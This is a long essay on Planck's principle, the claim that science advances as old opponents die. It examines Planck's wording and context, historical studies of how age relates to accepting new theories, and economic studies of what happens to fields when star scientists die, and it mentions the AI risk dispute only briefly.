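# Planck's principle: whether established scientists hold back new ideas, and whether the AI risk dispute fits the pattern

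## What Planck said and the separate claims inside it

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and newcomers grow up with the ideas, not because anyone persuades the opponents. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Historians, sociologists and economists have tried to test it, with mixed results, and people still often cite it when a senior scientist dismisses something new. It could also be applied to the dispute among experts over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both sides include well-known veterans, and either side could use the principle to dismiss the views of the other's veterans.

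Planck's remark combines several claims, though, and some may be true while others are false. His words and the quarrel he had in mind help distinguish them.

### Two passages and a paraphrase

Planck made the point at least twice. The version people usually quote comes from his short memoir, *A Scientific Autobiography*, where he wrote that a new truth in science wins not by persuading the people who resist it but because "its opponents eventually die" and the young people who replace them already know it. The memoir came out in Leipzig in 1948, the year after Planck's death, and the English edition, Planck and Gaynor's *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, in 1949.

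In the other version, Planck said that an important innovation seldom makes its way by winning over its opponents, for "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul" (Saul persecuted the early Christians until he converted and became the apostle Paul). This line comes from a lecture on the origin and effects of scientific ideas, which Planck gave to the Association of German Engineers in Berlin on 17 February 1933, according to the heading in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949). The lecture is fifteen years older than the memoir, but quotation pages often credit the line to the memoir, as does *Max Planck* on MacTutor, a history of mathematics site. The English text is from Planck's book *The Philosophy of Physics*, which Shaffer dates to 1936 in his *Introduction* to it. Gearhart's lecture slides *Max Planck* cite page 97 of that book for the line, and the collection *The New Science* reprints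 the lecture.

Both sentences are softer in German. Each uses the verb *pflegen*, "to tend to", so Planck wrote that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by convincing its opponents. In the German text of the lecture, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he calls Saul's conversion "eine große Seltenheit", a great rarity. The memoir's English translation makes this tendency sound almost like a law. It also omits the German phrase about opponents declaring themselves corrected, which concerns what people admit in public as much as what they come to think.

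The one-line version, that science advances one funeral at a time, goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, not Planck. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported that Samuelson used the saying in 1975 and credited Planck. The 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook *Economics* has "funeral by funeral, science progressed", in a passage on how long John Maynard Keynes's ideas took to become conventional wisdom. Samuelson's wording leaves out the newcomers, who mattered a good deal to Planck. Right after discussing Saul and Paul in the lecture, Planck turned to the planning of school teaching, which he called one of the most important conditions of scientific progress.

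### The quarrel over heat

Planck connected both passages to the dispute over the second law of thermodynamics, which came before quantum theory, and in the memoir he turns to radiation only after making the remark. Because he founded quantum theory, readers tend to assume that he was complaining about its reception. Global Advisors (2026), a consultancy, says quantum mechanics won because Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac grew up with quantum ideas, not because Planck's opponents were persuaded. *Science Advances By Funerals* (Barondes, 2014) also introduces the remark with Planck's work of 1900.

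The second law concerns processes that run one way. Heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and nothing can reverse this without leaving some other change behind. Rudolf Clausius, the German physicist who gave the law its exact form, had introduced a quantity called entropy. Planck used it in his doctoral thesis of 1879 to state the law generally, by saying that the total entropy of all the bodies involved increases in every natural process. He was 21, and by his own account the thesis had no effect. Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading physicist in Berlin, probably never read it. Gustav Kirchhoff, Helmholtz's colleague, rejected it, arguing that physicists can measure entropy only through reversible processes and so may not apply it to irreversible ones. Clausius did not answer Planck's letters and was out when Planck visited him in Bonn.

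Open opposition came later, from a movement called energetics. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald set out its programme in a lecture at Leipzig in 1887, the mathematician Georg Helm developed it in the same years, and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach supported it. They wanted to build physics and chemistry on energy alone, without atoms. They thought heat passed from hot to cold just as a weight sinks from a higher point to a lower one. If so, the second law does not need irreversibility, and temperature has no absolute zero, because only differences in temperature matter, as with height.

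Planck thought the analogy was plainly wrong. A pendulum swings past its lowest point and climbs the other side, but heat flowing between two bodies never overshoots and makes the colder body the hotter one. He wrote that his arguments "fell on deaf ears", and he blamed the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach.

Energetics lost to the atomic theory of the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. He treated a gas as a very large number of molecules and found a quantity, H, that falls as they collide. If entropy is taken as the negative of H, it rises. In 1933 Planck illustrated this with a vessel holding two powders in separate layers. Shaking the vessel mixes the powders, and further shaking does not separate them again. Boltzmann argued against Helm and Ostwald in person at a congress in Lübeck in September 1895. Arnold Sommerfeld, later a leading theoretical physicist, recalled that Boltzmann's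 arguments prevailed and that the young mathematicians there all took his side. Planck published his own attack on energetics after the congress, but later called his contribution "entirely superfluous" because the outcome would have been the same without it.

### How well the remark fits its own case

The dispute Planck described fits his principle badly. He gives few dates, but the open dispute lasted roughly ten years, from Ostwald's lecture of 1887 to the later 1890s. Even counted from Planck's 1879 thesis, it took less than twenty years, well short of a working life. The three men Planck named, Mach, Helm and Ostwald, were all still alive when it ended. They died in 1916, 1923 and 1932, all after Boltzmann, who won the argument and died in 1906.

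Age does not separate the two sides either. Ostwald, the chief opponent, was only five years older than Planck. Boltzmann, who did most to get Planck's point accepted, was well into middle age and, going by the dates in Lernhelfer's *Max Planck*, fourteen years older than Planck.

Planck himself changed his mind because of measurements. In the 1890s he agreed with Boltzmann about heat but disagreed with him about nearly all of the underlying theory. He admitted being "even hostile" to the atomic theory, because he took the growth of entropy to be as strict a law as the conservation of energy, while Boltzmann made it a matter of probability that allowed exceptions. Planck had also believed that Wien's law, a formula for heat radiation, followed from the second law of thermodynamics, and he had defended his derivation in print. By the autumn of 1900 experimenters in Berlin had shown that the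 formula failed at long wavelengths. Planck, then 42 and a full professor for eight years, found a new formula that fitted. To explain it he took up Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability, writing S = k log W, where W counts the ways of arranging a system's parts and k is a constant.

Ostwald, who had led the opposition, took longer to change his mind. The French physicist Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, and confirmed Albert Einstein's account of how molecular collisions produce it. In 1908, in his mid-fifties, Ostwald accepted atoms in a new edition of his chemistry textbook. He gave up energetics as a physical theory but kept it as a philosophy.

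Some evidence supports Planck. Kirchhoff, who had condemned the thesis, died in 1887, and Planck took over his Berlin post in 1889. Sommerfeld's memory of the young mathematicians fits the picture of a rising generation. Few energetists had converted by 1900, since Ostwald changed his mind thirteen years after Lübeck. Planck also said "rarely", so two conversions do not refute him.

But Planck's story is about evidence persuading scientists, so it does not support the moral he draws from it. In both tellings his thesis wins because a better theory comes from elsewhere, and in the lecture he adds that experiments gave the atomic idea its rapid success at the end of the century. Planck had learned something narrower and rather sadder from his own experience, which was that *his* arguments had not persuaded anybody.

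### Five claims in one sentence

**Opponents rarely convert.** Conversion here means a change of view by a scientist who stays in the field. To test the claim, a historian would list everyone who opposed an idea on record before the decisive evidence arrived, then follow all of them to the end of their careers. A list drawn only from famous holdouts would leave out the opponents who converted. The length of the follow-up also matters, as Ostwald's case shows. Some conversions may never be declared, since a scientist who quietly stops attacking a theory and begins to use it has probably converted.

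**Older scientists are less likely to accept a new idea than younger ones.** This could be true even if most scientists of every age eventually accepted the idea. Testing it would require ages and dates of acceptance for scientists who worked in the same specialty and faced the same evidence. "Age" can mean biological age or career age. Biological age, the years since birth, matters if people become less open to new ideas as they get older. Career age, the years since the doctorate or first publication, matters if scientists resist new ideas because of the work they have already done with older methods. The two can differ widely, as they do for someone who starts a scientific career at fifty.

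Eminence is also separate from age. In 1887 Ostwald, at 34, had a chair at Leipzig, while Planck, at 29, was an associate professor in Kiel in theoretical physics, a subject that universities barely recognised. Their doctorates were only a year apart, so when Planck complained that his voice was "not powerful enough", he was describing a gap in standing much more than one in age. Eminence might make a scientist either more or less resistant to new ideas, because a famous scientist has more reputation tied up in the old view but less to fear from backing an unpopular new one. A study that records only birth years cannot separate these effects from the effect of age.

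**Fields change mainly by cohort replacement.** Cohort replacement is a change in a field's average view that happens because some people leave and others enter, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in a field of 100 scientists, the number who accept a new theory rises from 20 to 60 while 50 people leave and 50 enter.

| Group | People | Acceptors at the start | Acceptors at the end |
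|---|---|---|---|
| Stay throughout | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave | 50 | 10 | – |
| Enter | 50 | – | 40 |
| Whole field | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Conversion adds 10 acceptors among those who stay. Replacement adds 30, because 40 acceptors came in and 10 went out. For a field of constant size the general rule is

change in acceptance = s(a₁ − a₀) + r(e − l)

where s is the share of the field that stays, a₀ and a₁ are the acceptance rates among those people before and after, r is the share that turns over, and e and l are the acceptance rates among entrants and leavers. Here that gives 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 10 points from conversion and 30 from replacement. Three quarters of the shift owes nothing to anyone changing their mind, and yet a quarter of the opponents who stayed (10 out of 40) did convert. Whether that counts as "rarely" is open to argument, so a field can change mainly by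 replacement while conversion is fairly common.

Testing this claim requires polling everyone in a field twice and recording names, to show who stayed, who left and who joined. Without such polls, the speed of the change is a useful clue. If careers last about forty years, a field of constant size loses about a quarter of its members in a decade. Replacement can then raise acceptance by at most 25 percentage points, and only if everyone who left opposed the idea and everyone who joined accepted it. If acceptance rose from 20 to 60 per cent in ten years, at least 15 points would have to come from scientists changing their minds. Nobody polled German physicists in 1887 and again in 1897, but replacement could have had little effect in a dispute that short, unless the field was growing fast.

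Growth in a field can change the share of scientists who accept an idea. If 20 of a field's 100 scientists accept it and 100 newcomers join, 80 of whom accept it, acceptance rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though no one has changed their mind or died.

Some older scientists also have to accept an idea before generational replacement can do much to spread it. A generation can grow up with the idea only if some established scientists are already teaching it or arguing for it, as Boltzmann, at 51, was doing in Lübeck.

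**Eminent people keep others out while they live.** This claim is about posts, prizes, money and space in journals, and it could be true even if no one's beliefs ever changed. Planck entered an essay for a Göttingen prize and won second place, with no first prize awarded. He blamed this on having sided with Helmholtz against Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's own professor of physics. The same stand won him support in Berlin, where he soon got his post. The best evidence would come from comparing fields whose leaders die unexpectedly in mid-career with similar fields whose leaders live on. Economists who did this for star scientists, roughly the top 5 percent by funding, citations, patents or honours, found that outsiders published more in the field after the death.

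**Resistance is irrational.** Planck never quite says this, but people who quote him usually mean it. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who took up the remark in 1962, did not think it followed. Judging whether resistance is irrational requires a standard for how far the evidence available at the time should have moved a careful person. Scientists are entrenched, in this sense, if past commitment to a view makes them move less than that. Being wrong in the end does not show that they were entrenched. In the 1890s Planck's pupil Ernst Zermelo published, with Planck's approval, an objection to Boltzmann's proof that entropy must rise. Zermelo had identified a real gap, because the proof relied on an unstated assumption about the disorder of the molecules. Planck therefore had a good reason to resist Boltzmann's theory, even though it turned out to be right.

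## Historical studies of who accepted new theories, and at what age

Charles Darwin expected his theory to win much as Planck later described. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859) he looked "with confidence to the future, to young and rising naturalists". In the 1780s the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had noted with satisfaction that young people were coming to chemistry "without prejudice", while many of their elders clung to the old theory of burning. Since the 1970s a few historians, sociologists and economists have tested such expectations against the historical record. Most of them list the scientists who worked on a question, work out from their writings when each accepted the new theory, and compare their ages.

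### Darwin and the British scientists

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), the philosopher of biology David Hull and his co-authors Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Darwin's prediction on Darwin's own theory by examining 67 British scientists. Ten years after the *Origin* appeared, 50 had accepted evolution and 17 had not. The accepters averaged 39.6 years old and the others 48.1, according to the summary in Nintil's blog essay *age and science*. The accepters were younger, as Darwin predicted, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution, and among the 50 accepters it did not predict who accepted it sooner.

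A gap of eight and a half years can explain so little only if ages varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about twelve years or more. With that much spread and only 17 holdouts, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly two to fifteen years. The effect is probably real, but guessing a British scientist's opinion from his age would have been only slightly more accurate than guessing without it.

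For Planck's principle, the share who accepted evolution matters more than the age gap. Three quarters of the sample accepted it within ten years, and most of them must have trained before the *Origin* was published, so they had not grown up with the idea. But the totals do not separate scientists who had argued for fixed species from those who had no declared view in 1859, and moving from no opinion to acceptance is much easier than reversing a declared position.

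Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker returned to the case in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). They followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance, according to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*. This barely contradicts Hull, Tessner and Diamond. In a sample of 78, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.22 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and at that size age accounts for 5 per cent of the variation. An effect as weak as the one in the 1978 paper could reach that threshold in one sample and miss it in the next.

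The number of holdouts also depends on what "Darwinism" means. The historian Edward Larson points out that the word could then refer to descent with modification, the idea that species evolve from other species, or to natural selection, Darwin's account of how they do so. By 1868 descent was well on its way to displacing special creation among mainstream scientists. Natural selection had less support, and even Thomas Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, never fully accepted it. A count based on natural selection in 1869 would therefore include many more holdouts, and they might not be older than the scientists who accepted it.

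### Economic historians and one physicist

Diamond, an economist, went on to study a change of method in his own subject. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, spread among American economic historians from the late 1950s. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he again found age to be only a weak factor. This is somewhat surprising, because older historians had to learn economics and statistics, not just change an opinion. Nintil suggests that older scientists have little trouble accepting a new view but are slow to notice how an unfamiliar method could help them. Diamond's result does little to support that suggestion, though it comes from one small discipline.

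Counts like these can show how many people changed their minds but not why. *Planck's Principle and Jeans's Conversion* (Geoffrey Gorham, 1991) examines one convert to Planck's quantum theory, the British mathematical physicist James Jeans, who had defended the classical account of heat radiation. Classical physics predicts that energy spreads evenly over every possible mode of vibration. Because there are endlessly many short waves, nearly all of a hot body's energy should end up in them, but this doesn't happen in real hot bodies. Jeans argued that the energy passes into the short waves so slowly that nobody ever observes the final balance, but Planck was unconvinced.

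By 1913 Jeans had given up this defence, and in 1914 he published a report that introduced many British physicists to the quantum. He was nineteen years younger than Planck. The argument that did most to persuade him came from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was older than both men. Poincaré took up the question at 57 and proved that Planck's formula requires energy to come in discrete steps. Gorham's case shows that an argument can change a determined opponent's mind. It cannot show how often that happens, since historians are interested in Jeans because he converted.

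### Oxygen, and a change in the age effect

H. Gilman McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), a study of the Chemical Revolution, paid more attention than the studies above to when in a dispute age matters. Chemists before Lavoisier explained burning as the release of a supposed substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier explained it by oxygen, a gas in the air that combines with whatever burns. McCann recorded which scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795 used the oxygen theory. Across all the papers, the younger the author, the more likely the paper was to use it, as Planck's principle predicts.

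The pattern is more complicated when the papers are grouped by date. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists converted more readily than older ones only after 1785, in the decade when most of the field converted. Friendship may explain the early conversions as much as age does, since these men saw Lavoisier's experiments and heard his reasoning before he had a finished theory.

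McCann also argued that the average age of a scientific community affects how readily all its members accept a new theory. French scientists were getting younger on average in these decades and British scientists older, and he thought this ageing slowed acceptance among British scientists of every age. That is a bolder claim than Planck's, and a comparison of two countries is not enough to establish it. Lavoisier worked in Paris, and Joseph Priestley, phlogiston's most stubborn defender, was British. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014), in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, calls Priestley "very much an exception" and says that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years once it could account for the main phenomena.

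### Professional risk and plate tectonics

The sociologist Peter Messeri thought McCann's sequence followed from a general rule, which he set out and tested in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988). He reasoned that young scientists may be keener on a new idea because they have built less of their work on the old one, but that supporting it is also riskier for them because they still need posts, grants and the good opinion of their seniors. Messeri expected the risk to outweigh the keenness while most of a field regards a theory as heresy, so that the first supporters would be mid-career and senior scientists. Once the theory is respectable and supporting it carries little risk, he expected younger scientists to adopt it faster. If he was right, observers can learn little from the ages on each side of a dispute, including the one over AI risk, unless they also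 know how risky each side was at the time.

Plate tectonics suited the test because scientific opinion of it changed so sharply. In the 1920s geologists attacked Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents drift, and it fell into almost universal disrepute. British geophysicists reconstructing the earth's ancient magnetic field revived interest in it in the mid-1950s, and a few distinguished scientists, including the Princeton geologist Harry Hess, took it up. Most earth scientists still thought it absurd well into the 1960s. In 1966 and 1967 results from marine geology, magnetism and earthquake studies together supported seafloor spreading, the idea that new ocean crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outward. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists accepted that the earth's crust consists of large moving plates.

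Supporting continental drift early could harm a geologist's career. American geologists used to say that anyone who supported drift before the 1960s had no academic future. Even in the late 1960s, the eminent British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was advising a young Cambridge lecturer to give up such "nonsense".

Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s, looking for the year each one adopted the "mobilist" programme, research that assumes the continents move, instead of continuing "stabilist" work, which assumes they do not. He also collected details of their training, research interests and careers, which let him control for specialty and eminence, since both go with age and might have produced an age gap by themselves. He measured age by career age rather than years since birth.

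| Period | Prevailing opinion | Career age of adopters compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1963 | Strongly against mobilism | 19 years older |
| 1964 | Strongly against mobilism | 23 years older |
| From 1966 | Turning in favour | Gap narrows, then adopters are younger |

The 23-year age gap is more than half a working life. It is also the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts, and it appeared when support mattered most to the new theory. After 1966 the pattern reversed, as Messeri had predicted.

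The reversal may also help explain why other studies find so little effect of age. If older scientists lead in the first years of a controversy and younger ones later, pooling the whole period averages the two effects and may give a result close to zero, even though age mattered a good deal throughout.

### Does the risk explanation hold up?

Messeri's data show who accepted drift first but not why, because he inferred the risk of early support from the state of opinion and did not measure whether early supporters suffered for it. Oleg Sobchuk and Bret Beheim, who study cultural change, share his interpretation in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025), writing that older scholars were "arguably" readier to accept unorthodox views because their jobs were safer. But there is at least one other explanation. Scientists with long careers in 1963 had started out when Wegener's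 proposal was still fresh in memory and knew the arguments for it at first hand. Their juniors had learned geology after the profession dismissed drift, and may have thought the question was closed. In that case, job security would not explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, a historian would have to compare early supporters of the same career age who did and did not have secure posts.

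Darwin's case also fits the hypothesis poorly. Evolution was scandalous in 1859, so the first converts should have been senior, but Hull, Tessner and Diamond found no link between age and speed of acceptance among those who converted by 1869. The risk may have been lower than it looks, since many British naturalists had private means and no academic post to lose. But that is a guess made after the fact, and a hypothesis becomes hard to refute if such a reason can always be found. McCann's chemists fit better, but Messeri knew their story when he framed the hypothesis, so they can't count as a fresh test, which leaves plate tectonics as the only real one.

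Diamond also studied how working on a risky theory affected scientists' careers. In the 1960s and early 1970s, some chemists believed in polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Diamond found that scientists who wrote about polywater, whether for or against, later received fewer citations than those who never worked on it, a loss worth roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. They were no more likely to leave university employment. The loss was modest, and because it affected critics as well as believers, it seems to have come from spending time on a dead subject rather than from heresy. American geologists in the 1950s may have faced harsher consequences, but the evidence for that is mostly what they remember hearing.

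Work on present-day careers offers a partial parallel. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports a statistical analysis of which scientists move into AI research from other fields. The likelihood of moving rises with age to a peak in mid-career and then falls, and it follows the same pattern with past status. Independently of age, scientists are less likely to move the longer they have worked in their current field. Because career age and time in one field usually go together, this result suggests that time invested in a particular line of work holds people back more than age itself. But a scientist who moves into AI is choosing where to work, and may have believed in its methods for years beforehand. The most senior scientists also do not lead the move into AI, whereas they did lead in the early years of the period Messeri studied.

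Eminence may have a different effect from age, though the studies of Darwin and cliometrics cover it less. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), on the rise of deep learning, supports a variant of Planck's principle in which the position and influence of established figures matter more than their age. Established scientists can also use their standing to support a new idea, as Hess did.

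### How much replacement could have done

Scientists accepted plate tectonics too quickly for deaths and retirements to explain the change. Works in Progress' *on the origin of continents* describes the theory as going from fringe to total acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight". A participant's memoir, *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), adds that the community adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it. Some major observations still seemed to contradict it, but scientists set these aside because the theory explained so much else. This is very different from older scientists refusing to look at the evidence.

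The field was growing, which gave newcomers more weight. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 earth scientists accepted moving continents in 1960 and that 80 per cent of the field did in 1970. Suppose also that 25 of the original 100 left, all of them stabilists, and that 75 newcomers joined, all of them mobilists, so that the field grew by half to 150. These assumptions favour cohort replacement as much as possible, but they raise acceptance only to 85 out of 150, or 57 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, 35 of the 65 remaining stabilists would still have had to change their minds.

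Some scientists held out for life as their field changed around them. Maurice Ewing, a leading American oceanographer, opposed continental drift until his death in 1974, and the geologist Meyerhoff fought plate tectonics until he died in 1994. Messeri called it practically a truism that the last adherents of a fading theory are elderly. Once all newcomers already hold the new view, no young scientists join the holdouts, and those who remain grow older. A historian who studies only a theory's last defenders will therefore always find the pattern Planck described.

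### Theories that lost

Nearly all this work concerns theories that won, which could distort it in two ways. First, resistance to these theories looks like error by definition. Suppose that young scientists accept 60 per cent of the new theories that turn out true and 30 per cent of those that turn out false, while older scientists accept 50 per cent and 10 per cent. A historian who looked only at winners would find the young slightly better at spotting the truth. Across all theories, however, older scientists would be more discerning, because they would be five times as likely to accept a true theory as a false one, while young scientists would be only twice as likely.

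In *The Polywater Episode and the Appraisal of Theories* (1988), Diamond tested whether young scientists also accept new ideas that turn out to be wrong. He studied polywater, a supposed discovery that began with Nikolai Fedyakin's research on water in the early 1960s (Distillations, *The Rise and Fall of Polywater*, 2020), and compared the ages of researchers whose writing he judged to be for, against or neutral towards it. Young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in polywater, so he found no sign that they accept new ideas indiscriminately. However, the effect of age is weak even for theories that proved right, and a study of one short episode could easily miss it. *Polywater and HPS* (2026) criticises parts of the paper's philosophy but calls its count of ages a promising step. Denis Rousseau's *Case Studies in Pathological Science* discusses polywater alongside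 cold fusion and "infinite dilution", the claim that a substance still acts after dilution has removed practically all of it. Comparing the ages of believers and doubters in those two episodes would be a natural next step.

The historian of science Frank Sulloway studied the largest sample that includes failed innovations. His chapter *Openness to Scientific Innovation* covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists, and its results support Planck's principle more strongly than any of the single cases do. In the main results, as quoted by Nintil, scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as those above it, and supporters and opponents differed in age by 14.6 years on average. The difference was almost twice that among the most committed on each side, though comparing extremes always widens a gap.

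The correlation between age and support varies widely among the controversies Sulloway averaged. For Freud's psychoanalysis it was −0.50 among 218 people, so age accounts for about a quarter of the variation in support. It was +0.09 among 43 people, indistinguishable from zero, for nineteenth-century attempts to refute spontaneous generation by vitalists, who held that life needs a special principle. *Sources of Scientific Innovation*, a commentary on a 2009 paper by the psychologist Dean Simonton, sorts innovations into radical, technical, controversial and conservative types and finds that the biographical traits of supporters differ by type. Its conservative examples are eugenics and vitalism. Young scientists seem to have been drawn to ideas that upset the established order, and much less to new ideas that defended it. If so, the age effect in a dispute depends partly on whether the new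 theory challenges that order.

Correcting the other distortion would favour Planck. Studies of successful theories leave out any true theory that established scientists suppressed for good, so they would understate the power of resistance. Nobody can count such theories, but continental drift came close to being one, because geologists rejected it for about forty years. Messeri measures the change from the 1960s. If he had measured it from the 1920s, it would have taken as long as a full career, and many of Wegener's original critics would have retired or died by the end.

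Yet their departure did not bring drift back. Their students had learned that continents stay put, and most of them believed it until the ocean data arrived, so four decades of generational turnover mostly passed on the old view. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the US National Center for Science Education, says that drift also addressed questions American geologists weren't asking, since few of them worked in the southern hemisphere, where much of the evidence lay.

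That difference limits what Messeri's sample can show, because his 96 scientists were all North American. Works in Progress argues that scientists discovered plate tectonics twice, once deliberately, by geologists in Europe and its colonies, and once by accident, by North American geophysicists. Messeri's hypothesis predicts a smaller age gap among the first supporters where drift was less of a heresy, and a European sample could test that.

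### What publications reveal about belief

Messeri and McCann both dated acceptance from scientists' publications, which are an imperfect sign of belief. A young geologist who privately believed in drift in 1962 but kept to safe topics would count as a non-adopter in Messeri's data. This does little harm to his hypothesis about who would dare to act, but it matters a great deal for Planck's principle, which concerns what people think. The nineteen-year gap could mean that older scientists were more open-minded, or that younger ones were equally persuaded but kept quiet.

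Messeri chose people who were active in relevant research, so the sample may also omit stabilists who left the subject rather than convert, which would make the field look more persuadable than it was. Differences in how often scientists publish introduce a smaller error. A scientist who publishes three relevant papers a year reveals a change of mind within months, while one who publishes every third year may seem to lag by a year or two. Established scientists often have students and collaborators to help them publish, so this would make older scientists look quicker to change their minds than they were. The error could shift dates by a year or so but could hardly create a gap of two decades in career age.

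Acceptance is also hard to assign to a single year. NCSE describes how sceptics of plate tectonics gave ground in stages, accepting it for the last 200 million years, for which the ocean floor gave precise reconstructions, but not for earlier eras. Planck similarly gave up part of classical physics when he introduced the quantum, but would not follow Einstein in treating light itself as made of quanta, because he thought that meant discarding the wave theory for a few controversial arguments. A historian who counts the first favourable paper will record such people as early converts, while one who waits for full acceptance will record them as late converts or holdouts. If older scientists tend to accept a theory piece by piece and younger ones all at once, the choice of date could create or erase an age effect.

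### Small numbers and different questions

Messeri's most striking figures come from very few people, because only a small number of his 96 scientists had adopted mobilism before 1966. If four had done so by some date, replacing one who had 35 years' experience with one who had five would cut the average career age by seven and a half years. A gap of 19 or 23 years would remain after one such change, but not after several. The early gap is therefore good evidence that senior scientists were well represented among the pioneers, but its size is less certain. The evidence for the reversal after 1966 is stronger, because most of the scientists who adopted mobilism did so then.

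Sobchuk and Beheim blame part of the disagreement between studies on their measuring different things. Some authors count only newcomers, others only deaths and retirements, and many ignore the fact that conditions change over time. Their remedy takes the split between conversion and replacement further, by counting entry and exit separately and allowing the group to grow or shrink. With φ as the share who hold a view at the start, they write

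RΔφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + rδ

where R is the size of the group at the end relative to the start, and i, e and r are the numbers who enter, leave and remain, each as a share of the starting group. φ_I and φ_E are the shares among entrants and leavers, and δ is the average change among those who remain.

They applied the method to fiction, tracking topics in 23,162 works by 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors changed the topics of fiction more than authors' changes of interest did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. Novelists don't face evidence that their subject matter is wrong, as geologists did with seafloor surveys, so they have less reason to change. Messeri's sample of 96 scientists is too small for the same calculation on geology, because it includes only some of those who entered or left the field in the 1960s.

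## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

The historical studies compare people who accepted a theory with people who resisted it. They cannot show how a field would have developed without one of its leaders, such as geology in the 1960s without Harry Hess or Maurice Ewing. A few economists have come closer by comparing fields whose leader died in mid-career with similar fields whose leader did not. The timing of such a death usually has little to do with the state of the research, so the comparison can show how the leader's presence affected the field.

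### The star's collaborators

Pierre Azoulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Joshua Graff Zivin of the University of California, San Diego, first studied people who had written papers with a star scientist who died. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) reported that these collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. Azoulay and Graff Zivin had expected them to compete for the vacant place or settle on a successor, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), but neither happened.

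The sample was 112 life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still doing research. The economists matched nearly all of their 5,267 co-authors on American medical school faculties to co-authors of stars who lived. They gave papers more weight if they appeared in frequently cited journals. Collaborators' output fell by 8 per cent after a star's death, or by 5 per cent when papers written with the star were left out. The gap between the two groups of co-authors took three or four years to become clear, about the length of a typical grant.

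The working-paper version, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), found no sign that the collaborators suffered because they had lost a patron who got them grants and introductions. Some of the stars had sat on review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, but their co-authors' output fell no more than that of other stars' co-authors. The output of the stars' former trainees also fell no more than that of other co-authors.

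Shared subject matter had a larger effect. The quarter of co-authors whose papers shared the most keywords with the star's lost roughly a further 11 per cent. People who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of an author list, and so may hardly have known the star, lost nothing. The economists concluded that the star had been a source of ideas, though they acknowledged having no measure of influence over journal editors.

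Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, found something similar with other data. They studied 63 star life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, followed 9,263 pairs of star and co-author, and measured how far apart each pair's research was by the journals they published in. After the death, output of high-quality work fell only among the co-authors whose research was closest to the star's. The total number of papers fell among both the closest and the most distant co-authors and held up best among those in between. The distant co-authors may have lost access to a skill that was hard to replace.

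Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang had data only on the star's co-authors, so they could not tell whether a death hurt the whole field or opened it to other researchers.

### Drawing the boundary of a field

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. The study began with 12,935 star life scientists, some chosen for their career achievements and others for a major award early or midway through their careers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at an average age of 61. Of those deaths, 185 were sudden and 229 followed a long illness.

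The economists needed a definition of a field that did not depend on collaborations or citations, since a star's death might change both. They used PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Professional indexers tag each paper there by content, using a fixed vocabulary. PubMed's "related articles" function compares these tags, along with the words in titles and abstracts, and lists the papers closest to any given one.

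For each star, the economists took every paper the star published as last author in the last five years of life. In the life sciences, that position marks the head of the laboratory. Each paper's related articles made up one subfield.

Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, was last author of 12 papers in his final five years, so he has 12 subfields in the study. PubMed listed 72 articles related to one of those papers, a 1998 *Science* paper on how budding yeast forms spores. A subfield here is much smaller than what most people would call a field, and closer to a single research problem. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star scientist have no paper in common.

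The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who did not die. Herskowitz's yeast paper has ten such matches. One is a study of the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz.

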